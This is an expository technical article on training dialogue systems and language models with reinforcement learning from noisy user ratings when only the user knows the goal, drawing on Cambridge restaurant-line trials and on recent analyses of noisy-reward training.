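# Learning a reward from noisy human feedback when only the user knows the goal

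## The problem of a goal that only the user knows

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers in future. The method suits tasks where nobody can write down the right behaviour in advance but a person or program can recognise a good result. When the system serves a user, the user is usually the one who can recognise a good result, so the designer has to find a substitute for the user's knowledge. Researchers first worked through this problem in detail on telephone systems that gave out information about restaurants. It now arises again with chatbots and with agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer for a user.

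### Rewards in games and in conversations

*A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the basic loop. At each step, the system observes a *state*, the facts about its situation that bear on what to do next, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state, and the system learns by changing that rule.

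An *episode* is one complete run of a task, such as a game or a telephone call, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that for tasks that never end, designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor to keep the sum finite. Telephone calls hardly need discounting because they are short. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) gives their usual length as six or seven turns and the usual discount factor as 0.99 or 1.

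The aim is to find a policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average return over all the ways an episode might go. Many algorithms estimate the return that each action in each state will lead to, and revise these estimates after every episode. A reward that arrives only at the end can therefore still influence the first actions, but one wrong verdict at the end of a call can also distort the estimates for everything the system did during it.

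The rules of Go define a win, so a program can determine the result from the board. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists wins and losses in games among the outcomes that software can check, along with mathematical answers, formal proofs, unit tests for code and facts in a database.

Now take two people who ring a restaurant information line and have, word for word, the same conversation. One wanted a phone number and got it. The other wanted a phone number and an address, and forgot to ask for the address. The transcripts match perfectly and only one caller has everything they rang for, so no program that reads the transcript alone can get both cases right. (There is a practical difference from games too: Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems*, point out that training a dialogue policy requires real people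 to serve as the environment, which is expensive.)

### The goal as a hidden variable

The true reward, R(*h*, *g*), depends on the whole interaction, *h*, and the *hidden goal*, *g*, which is what the user wants from the interaction. The system can access *h*, but neither it nor its designer can access *g*.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models this situation as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, the user picks a goal from a finite set, such as the dishes a cook might make or the folders where someone might save a file. The assistant observes the state of the world and every action the user takes, but not the goal. The reward for an action depends on the state, the goal and the action. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) states the situation in general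 form, as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward but only the human observes the parameter that determines it.

A system that doesn't know the user's goal can still act sensibly by assigning a probability to each possible goal, updating the probabilities as the user speaks, and choosing the action with the highest average return. Dialogue systems of the early 2010s worked much like this. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes a state made up of the user's goal, the latest utterance and the history of the dialogue. The system has to infer this state from the output of a speech recogniser that gets 15 to 30 per cent of words wrong in places such as cars and public spaces.

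A system can't reliably grade its own calls by the same running guess about the user's goal that it uses to choose its actions. If it mistook "English" for "Spanish" and found a Spanish restaurant, it would score the call as a success, so some information about the goal has to come from outside the guess.

In the model that Fern and colleagues used, such information arrives at the end of the episode, when someone's action reaches a goal state. If the episode ends when the user reaches a folder, that folder was the goal. A telephone call ends when the caller hangs up. According to Su and colleagues, callers often hang up as soon as they have what they need, but they also hang up when they lose patience, so a hang-up is weak evidence that the caller got what they needed.

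### One call with two verdicts

The worked example is a telephone system that engineers at the University of Cambridge ran, covering about 150 restaurants in the city. Callers could narrow the search by type of food, area and price, and ask for a phone number, address or postcode. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives a sample call in which the user's task was to find an expensive English restaurant and request its phone number and address. The user asked for an expensive place that serves English food, and the system offered one called Cote. The user asked for the phone number, received it, and said thank you and goodbye. Neither side mentioned the address, but the user rated the call a success.

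*Objective success* (Obj) is whether what the system supplied matches the task set in advance. The call fails on this measure because the address is missing. *Subjective success* (Subj) is whether the user reports success after the interaction, which the user does for this call.

The reward in these experiments was 20 × success − *N*, where success is 1 or 0 and *N* is the number of turns. A turn is one utterance by the user and the system's reply. The sample call took three turns. Its reward is −3 by the objective measure and 17 by the user's report.

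The formula gives one success the same weight as twenty turns. Young and colleagues offer some support for using success and length, noting that these are usually the most important predictors when researchers fit users' satisfaction ratings to measurable features of a dialogue. The weighting can still produce odd results. The Cambridge experiments allowed calls of up to 30 turns, and a success after 25 turns would earn −5, less than the −3 for a failure after three. But successful calls there averaged under ten turns, so in practice the 20 points for success far outweigh the penalty for length, and a wrong verdict on success changes the reward by the full 20.

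Two small variations on the sample call show where each measure would push a policy.

| Course of the call | Turns | Reward by Obj | Reward by Subj |
|---|---|---|---|
| User forgets the address and reports success | 3 | −3 | 17 |
| User asks for the address in an extra turn | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| System gives the address unasked, along with the phone number | 3 | 17 | 17 |

The user's report scores the call in which the user forgot about the address one point higher than the call in which the user remembered it. Training on such reports therefore doesn't reward a policy for offering the address or asking whether the caller needs anything else. Training on the objective measure strongly rewards both, at least as long as the tasks still require addresses.

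Even so, the case for Obj is not decisive, because it gives the system in the sample call −3 for the user's lapse of memory, although the system answered every question correctly. Su and colleagues explain that objective ratings have to be strict so that paid subjects exercise the system properly, so the measure partly tracks how carefully people follow instructions. There is also more than one objective measure. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) computed two: partial completion, which requires only that the system name a venue matching the task, and full completion, which also requires all the requested details. The Cote call meets the requirement for partial completion but not for full completion.

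The user's verdict is also ambiguous. In these experiments the question was "Did you find all the information you were looking for?", and by the end of the call the user was looking for less than the task required. A "yes" may therefore be accurate about what the user then had in mind but false about the task, and a person who really meant to eat at Cote might well need the missing information later. Gašić and colleagues conclude that neither measure is fully accurate, because both depend on the user following the instructions and asking for everything. The subjective measure is further distorted when users forget or confuse the task and then have to judge whether they completed it.

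More recently, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposed scoring conduct and result separately, with a process reward for how well an agent carried out each part of a task and a yes-or-no outcome label for whether it achieved the user's goal. An agent that finds the right product but then meets a login wall gets full marks for process and a failure for outcome. The Cote call fits that description fairly well, since the conduct was good but the result was incomplete. However, the outcome label depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and judging that requires knowing what the task was.

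### Proxy rewards and their errors

A *proxy reward* is any measurable signal used in training as a substitute for knowing whether the user's hidden goal was met. Obj and Subj are proxies, and so is the output of a *reward estimator*, a model trained to predict success or satisfaction. Su and colleagues wanted an estimator that could monitor a dialogue and judge its success whatever the user's goal, and they trained one version on simulated calls. Preference models, now common in chatbot training, learn from people's choices between two outcomes.

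A yes-or-no proxy can err in two directions. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of failed interactions that it marks as successes, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of successful interactions that it marks as failures. Suppose that 40 calls out of 100 fail, and that users approve 10 of those 40 and reject 3 of the 60 that succeed. The false-positive rate is 25 per cent and the false-negative rate is 5 per cent. Unlike these two rates, the overall error depends on the share of calls that fail. It is 13 per cent here, but would fall to 9 per cent if the policy improved until only 20 calls failed, even if users rated as before.

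Both rates also depend on what counts as a successful call. If success means full completion, the user's report on the Cote call is a false positive, but if it means whatever the user reports as success, Obj gives a false negative on the same call. Gašić and colleagues used full completion when they found that callers had approved more than half of the incomplete calls in their main trial. Readers who don't consider a forgotten address a failure of the system will discount that figure somewhat.

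*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), in which the Chinese company Alibaba's model developers study rewards for coding agents, states that false positives end up "reinforcing incorrect behaviors", while false negatives penalise correct ones. In its examples, the proxy is a set of software tests. Some tests had a typing error in the expected output, so a correct program could fail them. Others covered too little, so a program could pass without solving the problem.

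### Paid users, simulated users and the public

The objective measure requires a record of the user's task. In the Cambridge trials, software generated tasks at random, and the researchers gave them to people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A typical task was to find a pub that allows children and has a television, and to get its address, phone number and postcode. Simulated users, which are programs that play the caller, also start each dialogue with randomly generated goals. Engineers relied heavily on simulated users because, as Young and colleagues report, standard methods needed roughly 100,000 dialogues to optimise a policy for a realistic system. For both paid and simulated users, the goal is recorded before the call begins, so checking the call against it is routine.

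When someone calls because they want a restaurant, there is no record of their goal, so the objective measure can't be used to score the call. It can be used only when the user is paid or simulated and has been assigned a goal. One could train entirely on such users and hope that the policy carries over to real ones, but Young and colleagues warn that artificial goals inevitably create biases. They also warn that policies that score very well with a simulator can do poorly in the field, because the training process is extremely good at exploiting inconsistencies in the simulator.

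Su and colleagues describe three remaining difficulties for a system used by the public. Only the user knows the goal. Asking whether it was met intrudes on people who would rather hang up. The answers are also unreliable, because paid users forget parts of the task or worry that a bad rating will affect their pay, and members of the public may say yes to avoid seeming impolite. Each difficulty makes the others worse. Because the goal is hidden, nobody can check individual answers, and if asking annoys people, there will be few answers over which to average out random mistakes.

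### Chatbots and agents

The restaurant line had only a few possible goals, but a chatbot's users may want almost anything. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, says that a program can check mathematics, code and retrieval of facts, but mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, where a learned reward is worth using despite its drawbacks. Most practitioners would recognise this distinction.

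Even code is harder to check than it appears. The Qwen Team argue that every verifier is a proxy for human intent, and that people often cannot say what they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. In the coding tasks the team drew from real software projects, the intent behind a change could depend on offline discussions or project conventions missing from the written instruction. They regard users as the most faithful verifiers, so they train on what users say and do.

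Goals also change during a conversation. Designers of telephone systems commonly assumed that a caller's goal stayed fixed throughout the call. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) dropped that assumption in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. They spread tasks with known answers over several turns, with a simulated user who disclosed details gradually, revised some of them and switched between related tasks. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0 per cent to 80.5 per cent after six such changes.

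Inferring goals that the user never states is harder still. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) reports a test on planning problems in which language models were given some of a human's goals and had to name the rest. A Qwen model, generally the strongest in the test, identified 75 per cent of the hidden goals in one domain, while a Gemma model identified only 30 per cent in another. A model that misses a quarter or more of a user's goals is poorly placed to judge whether they have been met.

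## Asking users whether they succeeded

Only the user knows the goal, so the obvious way to find out whether a system met it is to ask the user. An answer that a user gives on request, or by pressing a button, is *explicit feedback*. In 2011 the Cambridge engineers trained a telephone system using callers' answers as the only measure of success. Because they had set every caller's task, they could count how often the answers disagreed with what the system had supplied.

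### Key presses, forms and buttons

In that trial, callers pressed 1 at the end of the call if they believed they had completed the task, and 0 if they didn't. For *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, also from 2011, Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues collected ratings on a web form. Callers who had held some real conversation with the system got a code at the end of the call, which they had to enter to unlock the form. This prevented people from rating calls they had never made.

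Commercial phone lines still ask in much the same way. Google Cloud's *CSAT Survey for IVR Calls* describes an automated satisfaction survey with a scale from 1 to 5, which the operator can announce before the caller reaches an agent or at the end of the call. *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback* (2021) describes a similar method for voice assistants, which ask the customer a question just after handling a request. Chatbots usually have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply, which don't interrupt the user but are easy to ignore. Unlike a key press in a phone survey, which covers the whole call, a click on one of these buttons covers only one reply, so a user can like three replies in a row and still leave without what they came for.

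### Forgetting and optimism

Callers can give a wrong rating because they forget a requirement, worry about payment or want to be polite. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, attribute much of the forgetting to the fact that paid callers don't actually need a restaurant. In their experience, these callers fail to follow the task exactly at least 20 per cent of the time. Some callers also hang up before giving a rating, and those who stay to press a key may not be typical.

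Data from Jurčíček and colleagues can separate forgetting from optimism. They tested three versions of a restaurant system on 140 people from Mechanical Turk, at $0.20 a call, and on 17 people in a Cambridge laboratory, at $0.80 a call. In the laboratory, a supervisor checked that callers followed their tasks and advised them on how to rate consistently. The researchers scored success by the caller's report, by the assigned task, and by an *inferred goal*, which an algorithm reconstructed from what the caller actually asked for. These are the averages over the three versions, weighted by the number of calls.

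| Callers | Calls | Success by caller's report | Success by assigned task | Success by inferred goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, unsupervised | 923 | 64% | 33% | 49% |
| Cambridge laboratory, supervised | 408 | 63% | 45% | 46% |

The unsupervised callers often strayed from their tasks, so the system scored much higher when judged by what they had asked for than by what they should have asked for. Supervision closed that gap on average, though the two scores still differed by a few points for individual versions. But supervised callers reported success about 18 points more often than the inferred goals justified, compared with about 15 points for unsupervised callers. Forgetting therefore explains only part of the error, and having someone in the room to explain the rating did little to reduce the rest.

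Jurčíček and colleagues also checked 30 rated calls by hand. Every call that a caller had rated a failure had failed, but so had many of those rated successes. The researchers concluded that callers report failure only if "something went seriously wrong". Failures were common in these calls because the speech recogniser got more than half of the callers' words wrong.

Carelessness is harder to measure, but it can do more damage when raters are paid, because a few keen and possibly careless people can supply a large share of the ratings. About half of the Mechanical Turk callers made fewer than three calls, while three people made more than 40 each.

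### Training on 2,960 rated calls

In 2011, Gašić and colleagues ran a trial with a directory of about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars, which was larger than the directory in the later Cambridge experiments. Over 24 days, 252 people made 2,960 rated calls. The reward followed the usual formula, and the caller's key press alone decided whether a call counted as a success. The system updated its policy after every call.

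The system started with a random policy, and its early calls went very badly. On 29 May, a caller who wanted a pub with a television asked whether the one the system suggested allowed children. It replied with the pub's phone number, and near the end of the call it said the caller was looking for a French restaurant. By 4 June, it could find a pub that met both conditions and give the address, postcode and phone number on request.

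Such fast learning depended on a statistical model called a *Gaussian process*. From the calls so far, the model predicts the return of each action in each state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar states have similar returns, so one call can inform predictions for many situations that have not yet come up. To choose an action, the system draws a random value from each action's predicted range and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore tries actions that might turn out well and mostly avoids those whose predicted returns are low with little uncertainty.

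After 680 calls, the learning system's success rate, as reported by callers, was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained on a simulated user. The simulated user took several person-years to develop. The learning system reached this rate despite slightly worse speech recognition, with 22.9 per cent of words wrong against 20.9 per cent for the simulator-trained policy.

The researchers then let training continue, expecting the success rate to settle near a maximum. Instead, it rose and fell with a period of about 1,500 calls. That pattern is weak evidence by itself, because 2,960 calls cover barely two periods. They had run four training sessions on a simulated user with no errors in speech or reward, and the success rates in those sessions fluctuated considerably as well.

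Early in the trial, callers' reports moved together with the objective measures of partial completion (a suitable venue) and full completion (a suitable venue and the requested details). At around call 1,500, the reports and the objective measures diverged.

Gašić and colleagues considered whether speech-recognition errors explained the dip in success, since the recogniser was making more of them late in the trial. They split the calls into two halves at call 1,469 and fitted a curve to each half, predicting the chance of a reported success from the share of words the recogniser got wrong. At the same error rate, the policy did significantly better in the second half than in the first, and matched the simulator-trained policy. Noisier calls could therefore account for the dip even while the policy was improving.

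The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain the split between reports and completion. Because the test measures success by callers' reports, the later policy would look more robust than it was if callers were becoming more lenient.

### Failures that callers miss

To investigate the split, the researchers compared reports with full completion under three policies.

| | Random policy | During learning | Simulator-trained policy |
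|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Calls reported as successes | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Tasks fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Chance of a reported success on a complete task | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance of a reported success on an incomplete task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The bottom row is the false-positive rate, the share of incomplete calls that callers approved. It was about a quarter with the random policy and more than two thirds with the simulator-trained policy. Callers also became less likely to reject a complete call, but their ratings were less informative overall. Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for an uninformative one, falls from 0.54 to 0.26 across the table.

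The random policy completed only about 20 tasks, so its 0.80 is a rough estimate. The main result, the rise from 0.26 to 0.68, is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the difference is large and the two figures come from about 94 and about 169 incomplete calls.

Gašić and colleagues read the table as showing that people judge a call partly by whether the system behaves sensibly. Failure is obvious when the system answers a question about children with a phone number, but once it behaves sensibly, callers find success and failure harder to tell apart and lean towards success. This would also explain why callers rejected a fifth of the complete calls under the random policy, where the system gave them everything they needed but otherwise behaved absurdly.

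Another possible explanation is that the failures changed more than the callers did. A random policy fails by not finding a pub at all. A trained policy is more likely to fail by leaving out a postcode, perhaps because the caller forgot to ask for it, and full completion counts both as the same failure. The table can't separate these explanations, and both probably contribute. Forgetfulness doesn't seem to be the only cause, because the supervised callers in Cambridge largely kept to their tasks and still overrated the system.

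Both readings imply a problem for training, because the failures that remain as the policy improves are the ones callers are least likely to report.

### What wrong ratings cost

Gašić and colleagues estimated the damage from errors with a simulated user, whose error rates they could set. They trained the system in three conditions: with no errors, with errors in the user's input at random rates of up to 50 per cent, and with a wrong reward 30 per cent of the time. Input errors reduced the success rate a little, and wrong rewards reduced it far more.

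The system's design makes this less surprising. It keeps a range of hypotheses about what the caller said, so it can recover from a misheard word by asking again, but it can't recover from a wrong reward this way. Its model allows for some noise in the rewards but assumes the amount is constant, whereas the error rates in the live trial changed as the policy improved.

A wrong-reward rate of 30 per cent was also realistic. In 1,952 of the recorded calls, the caller's rating matched whether the task was fully completed in 1,362 and disagreed in the other 30 per cent. The real errors were mostly in one direction, though, as about nine in ten disagreements across the whole trial were callers approving incomplete calls.

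They then trained one policy on all 1,952 calls and another on the 1,362 where the two measures agreed. Both were trained from recordings, so the system repeated the actions it had taken at the time and only revised its estimates of their value. They tested both policies on 2,000 simulated dialogues at a range of input error rates. The policy trained on the smaller set clearly did better, so for this system, including the 590 calls with doubtful ratings was worse than leaving them out. The test somewhat favours that policy, because a simulated user judges success against a goal set in advance, and the researchers had chosen the calls by their agreement with such goals.

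### Keeping only the calls where both measures agree

Two years later the group built this selection into live training. In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues again asked callers to press 1 or 0, and also computed objective success (Obj) after each call. The system learned only from calls where Obj agreed with the caller's report (Subj), so it would have ignored the Cote call, with its forgotten address.

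Of the first 1,274 calls, 1,081 passed the filter. Learning was smooth, with none of the inconsistencies seen in 2011. The researchers then tested the policy learned from about the first 1,000 calls on new callers, alongside two policies trained with a simulator.

| Training | Test calls | Success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 calls with people | 410 | 96.8% | 13.4 |
| 10,000 simulated dialogues | 400 | 93.5% | 12.5 |
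| 100,000 simulated dialogues | 397 | 91.2% | 11.6 |

Training on a thousand filtered calls worked better than training on ten thousand simulated ones. There was some evidence that further training on the simulator made the policy worse, perhaps because the policy was adapting to the simulator's quirks.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the filter, because the researchers had also changed the dialogue system and improved the way it explored new actions, and they didn't train an unfiltered version for comparison. The learning curve also stops at 1,274 calls. In the 2011 trial, the reports and the objective measures diverged only at around 1,500 calls, so a similar problem might have appeared with a little more training. The success rates in the table also appear to be callers' own reports, which overstate the success of any policy that behaves sensibly.

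At the error rates of the 2011 trial, the filter would also discard 57 per cent of incomplete calls but only 6 per cent of complete ones. The failures left for training are those bad enough for callers to notice, so the system seldom gets a low reward for a call that nearly succeeded. Filtering can discard a large share of all calls, and Su and colleagues needed about 850 to collect 500 that passed.

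These drawbacks are tolerable with paid callers, but the filter can't work with members of the public, because they have no assigned task from which to compute Obj. A goal inferred from the call can't replace the assigned task, because it contains only what the caller asked for. For the Cote call, the inferred goal would leave out the address, so Obj would match the mistaken rating that the filter is meant to catch. Jurčíček and colleagues also had to pay people to transcribe the recordings before they could infer any goals.

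### Ratings from the public

Unpaid users rarely choose to give ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of records from a coding assistant used inside Google, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 turns. The developers pressed a thumbs button on about 200 turns, or 0.6 per cent, and only 2 per cent of conversations contained any rating. The researchers attributed this to developers not being motivated to interrupt their work.

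People who have agreed to take part in a study behave quite differently from users of a public service. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a trial in which participants used an AI agent to analyse genetic data and filled in a form after each completed analysis. They returned 96 forms for 111 conversations (86.5 per cent). The true response rate may be higher, because one analysis could take several conversations. Response rates from recruited users therefore give little idea of how many ratings a public service will receive.

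Written comments are scarce too. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which just under 4 per cent contain any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They also interviewed 16 chatbot users. Some of the less experienced ones hadn't known they could give feedback, and one remarked that ChatGPT had never asked for it. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, the most common reason for not using the thumbs buttons was not knowing about them (27 of 78 answers), followed by lack of time or interest (21).

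Better labelling might help the first group, but reaching the second would require asking more insistently, which would be more intrusive. Su and colleagues instead asked less often, requesting a rating only when it would be useful.

A low response rate matters more because the people who answer probably aren't a random sample. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 per cent of users' messages, and explains that satisfied users often just leave. Suppose that 80 per cent of conversations succeed, and that 1 per cent of satisfied users and 3 per cent of dissatisfied users press a rating button. Even if every rating is honest, only 57 per cent will be positive.

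Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, audited a random sample of user ratings from a medical question-answering service run by Alibaba. They judged 96 per cent of likes to be reasonable but only 76 per cent of dislikes. They attribute the noise in such ratings to passing moods, tastes in style, expectations and chance.

This is the reverse of what the Cambridge researchers found. In the 2011 trial, about 66 per cent of reported successes were complete calls, while about 86 per cent of reported failures were incomplete, so the complaints were more reliable. The services differ, but so do the standards: the Cambridge researchers compared each rating with a task on record, while the Quark auditors could only judge whether a rating made sense for the answer the user received. An auditor may well approve of a fluent, plausible answer for the same reasons the user did, so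 the 96 per cent could include answers with errors that both missed. Some of the "unreasonable" dislikes may also come from people who wanted something they never spelled out.

There is some direct evidence that chatbot users fail to catch errors. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed one user who described checking answers as "more of a gut check" and another who admitted to copying and pasting without thinking when short of time. Nam and colleagues list users who are happy with plausible but subtly wrong answers as a basic problem for any evaluation that relies on feedback. A thumbs-up from such a user is like a reported success on an incomplete call.

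Users may also approve of conversations that go against their longer-term interests. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and flagged those that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against them. In the feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind at an above-average rate. The researchers acknowledge that some people may want to defer to the chatbot, in which case the rating accurately reflects what they wanted at the time. But some users later said they regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted for them, and a rating given right after the reply can't capture that regret.

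## What wrong rewards do to reinforcement learning

A system that learns from ratings responds to their average over many interactions, so one wrong rating usually does little harm. The harm depends on how errors change that average. If they are unrelated to the system's behaviour, they bring the average ratings for success and failure closer together. Errors that depend on its behaviour are more dangerous, because the system can learn to behave in ways that raters mistake for success.

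### How random errors shrink the reward

Callers who press the wrong key one time in ten, however the call went, make *random errors*. Their wrong ratings depend on nothing the policy does beyond succeeding or failing. Let *S* be 1 for a successful call and 0 for a failed one. Failed calls have an average rating equal to the false-positive rate, because only the mistaken ratings count as 1. Successful calls average one minus the false-negative rate. The gap between these averages is one minus both error rates, which is Youden's index, *J*. So for any call:

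expected rating = false-positive rate + *J* × *S*

With a false-positive rate of 25 per cent and a false-negative rate of 5 per cent, *J* is 0.70. Failed calls receive an average rating of 0.25 and successful calls 0.95, so a success raises the expected rating by 0.70 instead of by 1, as it would with error-free ratings.

The false-positive rate adds the same amount to every action's average rating, so it can't make one action look better than another. The rest of the average rating is the true success rate multiplied by *J*. If the reward contains nothing else and *J* is positive, the policy with the best average rating also has the best success rate. If *J* is zero, the ratings carry no information about success. If *J* is negative, failures get higher ratings than successes on average, so maximising ratings favours policies that fail more often.

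Even when *J* is positive, errors slow learning. Gašić and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs only the expected reward if it has unlimited training samples, but fast learning requires individual rewards close to their expected values. One can find out which of two policies succeeds more often by comparing their average ratings. Random errors multiply the difference between the averages by *J* but leave individual ratings about as scattered, so the number of calls needed is roughly proportional to 1/*J*². The comparison needs about four times as many calls at *J* = 0.5, and about fifteen times as many at 0.26, the value for the simulator-trained policy in the 2011 trial. At that trial's pace, collecting fifteen times as many calls would have taken about a year.

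### Rate, not fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how random errors in the rewards affect Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method widely used to train language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a checker scores each one 1 or 0. To get an answer's *advantage*, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

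Subtracting the average removes the false-positive rate from the formula above. After the division, right answers have an expected advantage *J*/σ higher than wrong ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Let *p* be the chance that the model answers a given prompt wrongly. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, *p* changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

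where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Since η, σ and the last term are all positive, the sign of *J* alone decides the direction. If *J* is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If it is zero, the model only drifts with the luck of sampling. If it is negative, wrong answers take over.

Rad and colleagues find that as long as *J* is positive, its size affects only the speed of training. They estimate that at *J* = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point. This is less than the fourfold increase calculated above because their equation follows the average path of training and leaves out the random variation from small samples.

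The result holds only if the errors are random, the training steps are small, and the answers are freshly sampled from the current model. The model must also answer the prompt correctly occasionally, because training can only reinforce answers the model produces.

A further assumption is that the reward includes no penalty for moving away from the original model. Many designers add one, called a KL penalty, to keep training stable. With the penalty, training settles at the point where moving further from the original model would add as much penalty as reward. A smaller *J* reduces the reward gained by moving, so the model settles closer to where it started, and more training won't make up the difference.

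Rad and colleagues tested the analysis on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python programming problems. They flipped the checker's verdicts at chosen rates, trained for 1,410 steps, and repeated each condition five times. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved at the first attempt.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
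|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts it should. But the experiment doesn't establish that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same performance, because every noisy run was still performing worse than the clean one when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell from these runs where training would eventually settle. If a developer can train for only 1,410 steps, slower learning produces a worse model.

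In the two rows with *J* = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, and the equation suggests why. Early on, when most answers are wrong, a checker that never accepts a wrong answer gives out few rewards. The scores then vary little, so σ is small and dividing by it enlarges the advantage of the right answers. A checker that accepts 70 per cent of wrong answers makes the scores vary much more, so σ is larger and the same *J* has less effect. The Cambridge callers' errors were also mostly false positives, although their system didn't divide rewards by a standard deviation.

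### When each turn has a cost

The reward in this analysis depends only on success. The Cambridge reward also subtracted a point for every turn, and wrong ratings don't affect this penalty because the system can count turns perfectly. Random rating errors therefore shrink the 20-point bonus for a real success to 20 × *J* on average, while the penalty for each turn stays at one point.

The error rates from the 2011 trial show how much this could matter. Suppose the system can either end a call now, leaving the task incomplete, or complete it in eight more turns. With accurate ratings, completing the task gains 20 − 8 = 12 points.

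| | Random policy | During learning | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J* | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Average bonus for a real success | 10.8 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Gain from eight more turns that complete the task | 2.8 | −0.6 | −2.8 |

When *J* falls below 0.4, giving up earns more reward on average than completing the task. At the 0.37 measured during learning, a policy that maximised its average reward would give up on this caller. More training wouldn't help, because giving up is the best policy for the reward the system receives. Random errors can therefore change which policy is best, as well as how long it takes to find, whenever the reward also contains a penalty that the errors don't affect. A designer who knew *J* could reduce the per-turn penalty to match, but *J* is hard to measure when only the users know their goals.

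This example is an illustration and does not reconstruct what the 2011 system learned. It assumes that callers' errors are random, and eight extra turns is a lot for a restaurant enquiry. Asking whether the caller needs anything else takes only one turn, so it would be worthwhile at all three values of *J*.

A respectable average *J* can still include a group of failures that the ratings don't reward the system for fixing. When the user forgets a detail, as in the Cote call, the user is almost certain to approve whether or not the system supplies it. Among such calls *J* is close to zero, so the expected gain from supplying the detail is too small to offset the penalty for even one extra turn.

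### A possible loop in the 2011 trial

In the 2011 trial, the simulator-trained policy had the lowest *J* and completed the most tasks. This suggests a possible explanation for the slow rise and fall in the success rate during that trial, though Gašić and colleagues didn't propose it and their published figures can't confirm it.

As the policy improves, its remaining failures become harder to notice. Callers approve more of them, so the false-positive rate rises and *J* falls. The bonus for actually completing a task then shrinks relative to the penalty for each turn, and the policy drifts towards shorter, less complete calls. Eventually its failures become obvious enough for callers to reject them, so *J* recovers and the bonus grows again relative to the penalty.

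A loop like this could cycle or settle at a middling policy. Cycling was more likely here because the system's estimates drew on all the ratings collected so far, including those from a time when callers caught more failures. This would have made it slow to respond to changes in *J*, and such delays tend to produce swings. The explanation also depends on the penalty for turns, unless the errors favoured some kinds of behaviour. *J* was well above zero for all three policies, so with a reward for success alone, random errors would have slowed the improvement without reversing it.

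The evidence for the loop is weak. The swings may be normal, since error-free training with a simulated user fluctuated too. The three values of *J* also come from three separate sets of calls, and the middle one is an average over the whole learning period. If the loop were real, *J* should have fallen before task completion fell and recovered before it recovered. Anyone with the recorded calls could check this by computing *J* for each successive few hundred calls.

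### Language models trained with faulty checkers

In 2026, several groups tested how well language models learn from faulty rewards. They used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so they could add errors at a known rate and then measure the model's true accuracy. Neither is possible when only the user knows the goal, so the results apply to user ratings only by analogy. The results also at first seem to contradict each other.

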